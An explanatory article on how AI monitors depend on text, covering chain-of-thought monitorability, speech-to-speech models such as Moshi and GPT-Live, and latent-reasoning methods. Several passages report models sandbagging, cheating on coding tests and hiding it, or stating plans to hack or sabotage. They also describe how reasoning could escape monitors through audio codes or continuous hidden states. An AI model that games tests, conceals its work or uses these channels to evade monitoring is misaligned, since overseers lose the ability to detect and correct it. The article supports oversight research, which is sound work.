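# Monitoring AI systems that do not work through text

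## Why most monitors of AI systems read text

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and scores how likely it is that something is wrong. Developers use monitors to stop an AI agent before it does damage, and to work out afterwards what it did. Nearly all monitors read text, because users type their requests, models write their answers, and the most capable models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Even an agent's stored memories and its messages to other agents are text today, as Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

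Some newer systems do not fit this arrangement. Speech-to-speech models take in and produce sound, and latent-reasoning models do their intermediate work in vectors of numbers. A monitor that depends on words has less to read in both cases, and sometimes nothing. How much that matters depends on why text was so useful for monitoring, which follows from how language models work.

### How a language model produces text

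Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. At every position in the text, each layer mixes in information from earlier positions (an operation known as attention) and transforms the result into a new vector. These new vectors, called activations or hidden states, hold the results of the model's computation so far in a form that nobody can read directly.

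At the top of the stack, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token. The program appends it to the text, runs the stack again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Sampling a token discards much of the information in the model's hidden state. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. The bottom layer starts each new pass only from tokens. The sampled token is therefore a text bottleneck, a point where information can pass only as words, which a monitor can read.

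Attention partly bypasses this bottleneck. It lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones, so information can move forward without appearing in the text. However, attention can't carry information back to lower layers. A result that the model reaches in layer 40 can feed layer 41 and above, at the same position or a later one, but it can reach layer 1 only as a token.

### The three places where monitors read

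An input monitor reads whatever reaches the model, such as the user's messages, the files the model opens, and the web pages it visits. It can catch requests for forbidden help, known tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and instructions an attacker has planted in a web page, but not a model that misbehaves on an innocent request.

An output monitor reads answers and actions, such as the commands an agent runs. It can catch dangerous content, deleted files or leaked data, but it is poor at detecting motive. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills ("sandbagging") gives wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes.

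The third place is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere wrote a position paper on its value to overseers, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They point out that misbehaving models often state in it what they are doing, with lines such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". A monitor that reads such a line can block the action before it happens.

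*Monitoring Monitorability*, published in late 2025 by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. The same monitor model was given three views of the agent's work: the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything. It did far better with only the reasoning than with only the actions and answers, and generally best with everything. The paper treats the action-only score, which was middling, as a baseline for how well monitoring would work if readable reasoning disappeared. Monitors that read the reasoning can still do poorly, though. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports very low scores on one task about flattering the user.

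### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard tasks, models have to write out useful reasoning and don't do so merely out of habit. Within a single pass, information only moves up through the layers. If each layer adds roughly one step of computation, a model with eighty layers can chain together about eighty dependent steps before it has to emit a token. The longest chain of computation a model can perform between steps a person could read is called its opaque serial depth. If a task needs a thousand steps, each depending on the result of the one before, this model can't finish it in a single pass. It has to write intermediate results as tokens and take them in again at the bottom layer, much as a person uses scratch paper for long division.

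Korbak and colleagues call the result the externalized reasoning property. Its first part, that models need to use the chain of thought as working memory, follows from the structure of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. The second part, that people can understand what the model writes there, is less secure. It holds for current models, which learned from human text and tend to use words as humans do, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving ordinary words private meanings.

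Models often reason aloud even on easier tasks that they could answer straight away. This habit helps monitors too, but Korbak and colleagues trust it less, since a model could drop it after learning that somebody is reading. They also leave open whether the worst harms need long reasoning. A single destructive command needs no plan, but they think long reasoning is likely to be needed for sabotage, or for a model to copy itself to another computer unnoticed, because both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

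A model's written reasoning can omit what a monitor is looking for, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, and compared its answers with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers' explanation is that a model may need many written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, and still take another fact into account in a single pass through the network. They expect monitoring to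 become reliable once the suspicious reasoning itself requires many passes in a row. If they are right, a chain-of-thought monitor is more likely to catch an elaborate plot than a simple bias.

Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could close the channel:

- Developers scale up reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Nothing in such training keeps the reasoning in legible English, and earlier experiments saw models drift away from it.
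- Developers train the chain of thought directly, for instance to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive. The reasoning may then reflect the model's decisions less well.
- Training on the answers spills over. The same weights often produce both reasoning and answer, so pressure to make answers look good can also make the reasoning look good.
- New architectures feed continuous thoughts, meaning hidden states in place of words, back into the model. This removes the bottleneck itself. The 25 experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagree on whether such designs will take over.

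The paper mentions a fifth route only among its limitations. As models get better at reasoning inside a single pass, fewer tasks count as hard. This is already happening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. AISI estimated that, with no written steps, Astra could solve 30.9-minute competition mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol, but warned that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) link this ability to better base models and some changes of architecture, and they expect models to become harder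 to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that caused the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. It depends on the monitor as much as on the model, so faithful reasoning is not always monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French. A monitor that cannot read French cannot use any of the information in that reasoning.

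Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) encountered a less artificial version of the problem in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, the model attributed a buffer overflow to null characters inside a string. The jury unanimously accepted this, even though the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so no overflow occurs. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original grades much more closely than the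 jury did, so missing information probably doesn't explain the jury's failure.

Guan and colleagues argue that overseers mostly need monitorability and can do without proof of faithfulness. That seems right for catching misbehaviour. Their definition of monitorability does not mention text, so it also applies to monitors that use sound or activations.

### Recall, false alarms and rare events

A monitor usually returns a score, and whoever runs it sets a threshold above which a case raises an alarm. Recall is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.0.

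Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad cases at the false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate. A monitor that ranks 90% of bad cases above every good case and scatters the rest at random among the good ones has an AUROC of 0.95. So does a monitor that ranks every bad case above 95% of the good cases but below the remaining 5%. If the operator can tolerate only 1% false alarms, the first monitor catches about 90% of bad cases and the second catches none.

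Low false-alarm rates matter so much because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the system misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions. In a million interactions, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 bad cases and raise false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 good ones, or about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. In a laboratory test with 1,000 bad cases and 1,000 good ones, the same monitor would catch 900 bad cases and raise 10 false alarms.

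Guan and colleagues avoid this dependence by multiplying recall by the share of good cases that raise no alarm. The monitor above scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, in both settings. This score allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates, but an operator can't predict the number of alarms from it alone.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system responds by discarding the suspicious action and having the model try again. Such a monitor is probably not useful if a person has to read each case. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing monitors frequently flag harmless reasoning.

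Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and conceal it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. They then trained the model, but not the monitor, so that the model's reasoning revealed more about its output. The monitor then caught 54.5% of the cheating, but its false-alarm rate rose to 20.1%. When the training also penalised changes in how the model's output followed from its reasoning, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. If one interaction in 10,000 is bad, the first training method produces about 160,000 more false alarms per million interactions than the second, so most operators would presumably choose the second even though it catches less of the cheating.

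### What a text monitor can read in different systems

The older design for voice assistants, the cascade, uses one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to turn the reply into speech. A monitor can read the text that passes between them. A speech-to-speech model replaces all three programs and uses audio tokens, which are code numbers for short slices of sound. A latent reasoner still converses in text but does its intermediate reasoning in hidden states. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical system that combines both changes and keeps no text.

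| System | Input | Reasoning | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Readable | Readable where the model writes a chain of thought | Readable |
| Voice cascade | Readable as a transcript | Readable where the model writes a chain of thought | Readable before the last program voices it |
| Speech-to-speech model | Sound | Readable only in designs that also generate text | Sound, in some designs with text alongside |
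| Latent reasoner | Readable | Partly or wholly hidden states | Readable |
| Hypothetical system with no text | Sound or other signals | Hidden states | Sound or physical actions |

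## Speech-to-speech models and the text that is left inside them

In a voice cascade, everything passes through text twice, once after the speech recogniser and once before the voice synthesiser. Speech-to-speech models, which handle sound from end to end, deliberately remove both text steps. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice model built at the AI laboratory Kyutai and counts the removal of the "information bottleneck of text" among the model's benefits.

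They have three complaints about cascades. The delays of the separate programs add up to several seconds, while people in conversation reply after about 230 milliseconds on average. Text leaves out emotion, accent and background sounds. And a cascade has to detect when the user's turn is over, although people talk over each other for 10 to 20% of speaking time. Cascades are still common in business, though. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (Nishi, 2026) mentions customer-service calls at DoorDash and GE Appliances.

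### From sound to code numbers and back

Language models predict the next item from a fixed list, but sound does not come in such items. A neural codec solves this with an encoder network that compresses sound into code numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the sound from them. Moshi's codec, Mimi, is a well-documented example.

The Mimi codec receives 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Its encoder turns each frame, an 80-millisecond slice of 1,920 measurements, into one vector of 512 numbers, which gives 12.5 frames per second. The codec then replaces the vector with entries from a fixed list, called a codebook. A single codebook that described every possible frame accurately would be impossibly big, so codecs use several small ones in a row, a method known as residual vector quantization.

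Suppose for simplicity that the vector is a single number, 7.2. The first codebook contains the entries 0, 5 and 10. The codec picks the nearest, 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.2. The second codebook contains the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so the codec picks 2, which leaves 0.2. The third codebook has entries in steps of 0.1, including 0.2. The codec stores only the positions of the three entries in their codebooks, and the decoder looks them up and adds them: 5 + 2 + 0.2 = 7.2. Mimi uses eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each, so it stores only 16,384 entries, which can combine in 2<sup>88</sup> ways.

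The positions are the audio tokens, and their number follows directly:

- 12.5 frames per second × 8 codes per frame = 100 audio tokens per second.
- A choice among 2,048 entries carries 11 bits, so the stream carries 1,100 bits per second.
- The same speech written out in English takes 3 or 4 text tokens per second. Five minutes of speech are 30,000 audio tokens, or roughly 1,000 text tokens.

Unlike in the textbook method, Mimi's first code is not part of the chain of remainders. Kyutai also trained this code to imitate WavLM, a network that had learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings, so that the code would reflect which speech sounds occur in the frame. The other seven codes mostly capture the voice and the acoustics. In a test of using the first code to distinguish sounds such as "beg" and "bag", the imitation cut the error rate from about 23% to about 8%. A text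 monitor still could not read this code, because it covers 80 milliseconds, less than most words, and its number has no fixed spelling. A monitor would have to learn the code itself, or decode it to sound and transcribe that.

To generate speech, a transformer predicts the next codes from the earlier ones, much as a text model predicts the next word. Running a model with 7 billion parameters 100 times a second would be too slow for live conversation, so Moshi uses two transformers. A large one runs once per frame and summarises the conversation so far in one vector. A small one with six layers uses this vector to predict the frame's codes one by one, each depending on the ones before it. The decoder then turns the frame into 80 milliseconds of sound.

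Moshi is also full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Every frame has eight codes for the user's voice and eight for Moshi's own, and Moshi keeps generating its codes even while it is silent. Nothing in the data marks the end of a turn. In practice, Moshi responds in about 200 milliseconds.

### Continuous vectors instead of codes

Some audio models skip the codebooks and generate the encoder's vectors directly. The decoder doesn't strictly need the rounding. During half of Mimi's training, Kyutai fed the decoder the unrounded vectors, which improved some measures of sound quality. The codes mainly serve the transformer, which can assign a probability to each of 2,048 entries but not to each of infinitely many vectors.

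A model without codes therefore needs another way to choose its output, usually diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a plausible vector. This avoids the eight predictions per frame. The diffusion models that Défossez and colleagues reviewed in 2024 generated music and general audio, but not yet in real time, and had not been shown to sustain consistent speech.

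The two variants are equally opaque to a monitor that reads text, but they differ in how much information can pass from one frame to the next. Eight codes hold 88 bits, while a vector of 512 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 8,192. Much of that capacity would be taken up by noise, but an overseer would still find it much harder to bound what a model could pass to itself with vectors than with codes.

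### Moshi's text stream

Moshi also predicts a text token in every frame. Kyutai named this text stream "Inner Monologue", which is misleading to readers who expect a chain of thought, because the stream contains the words Moshi says aloud and no reasoning. Each word is placed at the frame where it begins. About 65% of the positions hold only padding, because there are about 12 frames a second and people speak fewer words than that. Kyutai left out the user's half of the conversation because transcribing it live would have been difficult and would have required the separate speech recogniser the developers wanted to avoid.

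The text token comes first in each frame. As *RetroThinker* (2026), a later paper on speech models, explains, the large transformer predicts it, and the small one then predicts the eight audio tokens. Adding this one token made a large difference. On spoken versions of three sets of quiz questions, Moshi's accuracy compared as follows with a version trained without the text stream, and with Helium, the text model that Kyutai built Moshi from:

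| Question set | Moshi without text stream | Moshi | Helium, questions in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

The likely reason is that Helium learned its facts as text, and predicting words gives Moshi better access to them. Moshi probably doesn't use the stream for intermediate reasoning, because it can only write words there that it also speaks.

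The role of the text depends on its timing. Kyutai showed this by training versions of the model in which one stream lagged the other by two seconds. When the text came first, the words determined the sound, and the model worked as a voice synthesizer. When the sound came first, the text only recorded what the sound already contained, and the same architecture worked as a speech recogniser. An overseer therefore can't tell from the presence of a text stream alone whether the text shapes the speech or only follows it.

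In the conversational model Moshi, the text stream shapes the speech. If an operator forces the token that announces a new word into the stream, Moshi starts talking immediately. Nishi used the stream to keep Moshi and a derivative called PersonaPlex quiet, because both sometimes break a long silence for no reason. Given five minutes of perfect digital silence after answering a question, Moshi began to speak in 30% of 40 trials and PersonaPlex in 27.5%. For each word that appears in the text stream after a pause, Nishi's program compares the model's prediction with what the model would have predicted had the user's last utterance been muted. If the two are nearly the same, the word is not a response to the user, and the program withholds it. In 400 further trials per model, this measure separated every spurious start from every genuine answer, though the trials used only one spoken request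 and one microphone.

The same experiment shows how little warning the text can give. A monitor reading the text stream would have seen only padding until Moshi spoke. One frame before each of the 23 spurious starts, the probability of a word in that stream was below one in a billion, and in the next frame it was at least 96%. Nishi attributes the jump to the model's reaction to its own earlier output, which during the minutes of silence consisted of padding and codes for near-silent sound.

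This is possible because the small transformer that generates the sound receives the large transformer's vector directly, along with the text token. Tone, emphasis and, in principle, words can therefore reach the voice without appearing in the text. In each frame, the text token carries at most about 15 bits, and the eight audio codes carry up to 88. Both the token and the codes go back into the bottom layer of the large transformer at the next step, so the audio codes could serve as working memory, as written words do in a chain of thought.

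Five minutes of silence are 3,750 frames, and Moshi's large transformer has 32 layers, so a computation could pass through up to 120,000 layers in sequence without Moshi producing a single word. This is the architecture's upper limit; nobody trained Moshi to think this way, and its quiz scores don't suggest that it does. But many different combinations of its codes decode to near-silence, and a person listening to the output could not tell them apart.

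### GPT-Live

Moshi is a small research model from 2024. By late 2026, full-duplex speech had reached ordinary users, but much less is public about how the commercial models work than about Moshi.

OpenAI has released all three designs, one after another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within one model but still had to wait for the user to finish speaking. GPT-Live, which replaced it as the default in July 2026, is full duplex and decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Developers have had access to it through OpenAI's programming interface (API) since September.

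GPT-Live also splits talking from thinking. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes it to a separate model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result arrives. In the API, developers can choose the second model, such as GPT-6 Astra or one from another company (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026). The two parts run on separate paths, so a slow search can delay its own result but can't delay the audio (Uberti and Malkani, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, 2026).

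OpenAI's engineers and documentation describe text in four places around the voice model.

The API supplies a transcript of the user's speech and the text of the model's response. For ChatGPT, a server then splits the overlapping speech into separate messages, using partial transcripts and timing to work out who is speaking. Uberti and Malkani say the chat display and parts of the company's analytics and safety systems need these messages. The wording of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more audio comes in.

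The voice model delegates work to a second model, which is a text model and returns its answers as text. A developer who runs the second model can send back up to 500 tokens at a time, marked either as something to say aloud or as background that the voice model should know but not announce.

**Instructions and history.** A developer can give the voice model written instructions and earlier messages at the start of a session.

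**Long conversations.** OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* puts the model's working context at 128,000 tokens, including "audio tokens that don't appear in the transcript". When the context is more than 90% full, a fresh copy of the voice model takes over. It receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and a summary of older ones. The words "messages" and "summary" suggest that this history is plain text, though OpenAI does not specify the format. If so, the handover is a text bottleneck, and anything the old copy had picked up from the user's tone would be lost unless a person or program had written it down.

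OpenAI does not disclose whether GPT-Live produces its response text before, with or after the sound, or whether the voice model has any internal text that users and developers never see. The Moshi experiments depended on these details. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation but describes no such internal text. The term "audio tokens" is also ambiguous, because it suggests codes like Mimi's but a company could also count continuous vectors as tokens. Outsiders cannot check because, as Nishi notes, neither GPT-Live nor Google's Gemini Live has public weights.

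### Gemini Live

Google's live voice models also work on sound directly. *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, by Xu and Sainath of Google, announced an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio for live voice agents and its rollout across Google's products. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live followed on March 26, 2026, according to the newsletter *Google Unveils Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026). The conference organiser AI Engineer, summarising a Google talk from April, describes the newer model as full duplex and sound-to-sound, with text in real time.

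Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview* lists audio, video and text as inputs, audio and text as outputs, and both "thinking" and calls to outside functions as supported. This differs somewhat from GPT-Live's arrangement, since the model that talks can apparently also reason. If it reasons in written words before it answers, a monitor inside Google could read them much like any chain of thought. But the list doesn't show whether the model writes out its reasoning in full, whether it does so before speaking, or whether it also reasons while speaking. The text output has the same ambiguity as GPT-Live's response text.

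### When text carries the computation

A voice system counts as text-free if removing the text inside it would not change its later behaviour. In that case the text is a by-product; otherwise, it carries part of the computation. The same system can contain both kinds of text.

| Text | Effect of removing it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi's text stream | Moshi would choose different sounds | Carries the choice of words, but not everything that leads to it |
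| Transcript made for display | The screen would be blank and the conversation would continue | By-product |
| GPT-Live's exchange with a text model | Hard questions would go unanswered | Carries the delegated work |
| Call to an outside function | The action would not happen | Carries the action, but not the reasons for it |
| Response text of GPT-Live and Gemini Live | Not disclosed | Unknown |

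In OpenAI's older Realtime API, the speech-to-speech model works on the sound itself, and the transcript of what the user said is a by-product, written by a transcription model that the developer picks. GPT-Live has a mode in which the developer runs the second model, and there the second model relies on the same kind of transcript. The voice model signals that it needs help but doesn't describe the task, so OpenAI tells developers to work out what the user wants from the transcript and their own records. It also warns that transcripts may contain mistakes. A misheard word that would be harmless if the transcript were only displayed could lead to the wrong booking here. The arrangement is rather convenient for a monitor, because the second model acts on the same words that the monitor reads.

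Copies of a voice model can also talk to each other by passing audio codes directly, without any text or sound. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) describes two copies of Moshi connected this way, acting out a call to arrange a medical appointment. Each copy predicts its own words as text, so an overseer with access to both text streams could have followed the whole call. The overseer would have only the codes if the models worked without text, which is the goal in the subtitle of *MOSS-Speech* (2025), "Towards True Speech-to-Speech Models Without Text Guidance".

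Delegation is the hardest case to classify because it leaves GPT-Live only partly readable. The most difficult work goes through a text model, where a monitor can read the request, the answer and perhaps a chain of thought. But the voice model decides when to ask for help, and it can handle the rest without putting anything into words before it speaks. How much this matters depends on what the voice model can do alone, which for now seems to be fairly little. OpenAI's safety group concluded that GPT-Live without delegation could not plausibly reach the company's "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The voice model can't run code, and OpenAI says it will reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before giving it more tools.

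That reassurance applies to harms that require long reasoning or technical skill. It is weaker for harms done through conversation itself, such as encouraging a lonely user to depend on the model or pressuring someone who is already distressed. A speech model can cause these harms without a second model, and its tone may matter as much as its wording. The final transcript would record the words, as far as it is accurate, but not the voice or the processing that produced them.

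A by-product transcript is useful to an output monitor because it shows roughly what the user heard, but it doesn't limit what the model can work out unseen, since the model never needed it. Text that the model uses in its computation does limit this, but only to the extent that the model depends on it. Moshi depends on its text only partly, since a version without the text stream could still talk and answer a fifth of the Llama Questions. A stronger model might do much more without text.

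The companies behind GPT-Live and Gemini Live could measure this dependence themselves by forcing a different word into the response text mid-sentence and listening to the speech that follows. If the speech changes to match the new word, the text helps to steer it, as in Moshi. If the speech continues with the original word, the text is only a transcript.

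## Latent reasoning in continuous states instead of words

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a model does in its hidden states without writing it out in words. The term covers three different things, only one of which removes the text between steps.

### Three meanings of the term

Until about 2024, researchers mostly used "latent reasoning" to mean the ordinary computation inside a single pass through a model's layers. For example, a model asked to name the mother of a song's singer can work out who the singer is in its middle layers and who the mother is in later ones. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier experiments that recovered such intermediate results from hidden states. Every language model reasons in this sense, including those with a readable chain of thought.

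Much of the newer work is about continuous thoughts, which the model feeds back into its bottom layer in place of tokens. While the model does this, its reasoning does not have to pass through text.

The term "latent reasoning" also covers looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. A looped model still samples a token after the last loop and continues from it, so the token bottleneck remains. But it can do much more computation between tokens.

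### The update rule

Continuous thoughts change one line of the procedure by which a language model produces text:

| | Ordinary text | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| Run the layers | h<sub>t</sub> = F(e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>t</sub>) | h<sub>t</sub> = F(e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>t</sub>) |
| Choose a token | Draw x<sub>t+1</sub> from softmax(W h<sub>t</sub>) | No token |
| Form the next input | e<sub>t+1</sub> = E(x<sub>t+1</sub>) | e<sub>t+1</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> |

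Here e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>t</sub> are the input vectors so far, F is the stack of layers, and h<sub>t</sub> is the last hidden state at position t. The matrix W and the softmax function turn the hidden state into token probabilities, and E looks up the input vector of the chosen token. The shortcut is possible because a hidden state has as many numbers as an input vector. In Coconut, the method Hao and colleagues introduced, one special token switches the model into latent mode and another switches it back to text.

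### Why developers want it

A chain of thought is slow because each token needs its own pass through the layers, and the passes have to run one after another. Hao and colleagues argue that all of these tokens get about the same amount of computation, even though most only keep the text fluent and a few require difficult planning.

A continuous thought can also hold far more than the roughly 17 bits in a token. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if hidden states represent information in a certain linear way, expressing m latent steps in text without loss takes a number of tokens at least proportional to m × d / log V, where d is the length of the hidden state and V is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B, the paper gives a ratio of 377 tokens per latent step, or about 1.6 bits for each number in the hidden state. This is a limit on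 capacity, and existing methods fall far short of it. In the experiments below, one continuous thought typically replaces between four and ten tokens.

Hao and colleagues also hoped that a thought could keep several possible next steps open, where a written chain has to commit to one.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) point out that a looped model can learn from ordinary text, without worked examples of reasoning, and needs less memory than a model that writes very long chains of reasoning. They also hope it can capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

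### Training a model to think without words

Ordinary training compares each token the model predicts with the corresponding token in a written solution. A continuous thought has no such target, because nobody knows what the correct hidden state would be. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all work around this by starting from written solutions, which each method uses differently.

**Coconut** replaces the written steps in stages. For arithmetic, two continuous thoughts take the place of each step. With a solution of three steps, training proceeds like this:

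| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24 |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, then 6 × 4 = 24 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts |

The last stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes any reasoning text left in longer solutions. The training error comes only from the answer and any reasoning text not yet deleted. Training therefore shapes each thought only to help the model predict what follows, and the thought does not have to be a compressed copy of the step it replaced.

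The stages were essential. Using GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, Coconut solved 34.1% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8k. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained with six thoughts from the start, accuracy was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer immediately. The training is also slow. A model can process a whole written solution in one pass during training because all the tokens are known in advance. But each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so n thoughts take n + 1 sequential passes.

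**CODI**, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, proposed as a replacement for the stages, has one model play both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it sees the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and then has to give the answer. A third part of the training error pulls the two together at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". The student's hidden states at the colon should match the teacher's in every layer. The total error is a weighted sum:

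L = α L<sub>teacher</sub> + β L<sub>student</sub> + γ L<sub>match</sub>

The colon is a good place for this because the teacher has processed all the written reasoning by that point. If the reasoning ends with the result, however, the teacher can copy it, and its hidden state at the colon will contain little information about how to derive the result. Shen and colleagues therefore remove the last step from the training solutions.

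*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Coconut improved as the number of latent thoughts rose from one to four, but that its accuracy could collapse to 12.5% at five. In the collapsed models, the thoughts had become almost identical. They still contained numbers but had largely lost operators such as plus and minus. To prevent this, SIM-CoT trains the model with a second network, the decoder, which receives only the k-th thought and has to reconstruct the k-th written step from it. The reconstruction error is passed back into the main model and changes the thought. After training, developers can discard the decoder, so that it adds no computation when the model is in use, or keep it to read the thoughts.

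### Looped layers

The model of Geiping and colleagues, called Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two of them form an opening block P, four a block R that the model repeats, and two a closing block C. With r loops, the model computes the next token as follows:

- e = P(x) turns the text so far into vectors.
- s<sub>0</sub> is a starting state of random numbers.
- s<sub>i</sub> = R(e, s<sub>i−1</sub>), for i from 1 to r, refines the state in each loop.
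- p = C(s<sub>r</sub>) gives the probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Each loop receives the input e again, which keeps the process stable and stops it from drifting from the question. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32 so that the model would later work with different numbers. To save memory, training used only the last eight loops to adjust the weights.

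The first two attempts to train the model failed. In the first, the hidden states of all tokens in a text became the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt solved both problems with different normalization and a much lower learning rate. On GSM8k, the finished model solves almost no problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% if the grader is lenient about answer format. Performance on easier tasks improves little after about eight loops.

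In that GSM8k test, the model also wrote out its reasoning, which shows that loops and a chain of thought can work together. This is better for a monitor than continuous thoughts because there is still text to read, but each written token can now involve much more unseen computation. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two loops per token without further training. This also lets information pass from one token to the next without appearing in the text, so a looped model that does this is partly a continuous-thought model.

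*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop requires another full pass through the shared block, and that in a standard implementation the memory for attention grows in proportion to the number of loops. Huginn, however, could reuse memory between loops with little effect on quality. Looping has apparently moved beyond research models, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a looped design.

### Accuracy and speed against written reasoning

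The next table shows the percentage of GSM8k problems solved. The figures are from Wei and colleagues, except those for LOTUS, a newer method, which are from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026). The models in the last three rows are from Meta's LLaMA family.

| Model | No reasoning | Coconut | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
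|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | 19.1 | 36.6 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 28.8 | 33.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 38.3 | – | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 39.5 | – | 61.1 | 64.1 | – | 71.7 |

The written solutions were about 25 tokens long, while CODI used six continuous thoughts. CODI matched written reasoning on the smallest model but fell six to eleven points behind on the larger ones. SIM-CoT recovered only part of that gap.

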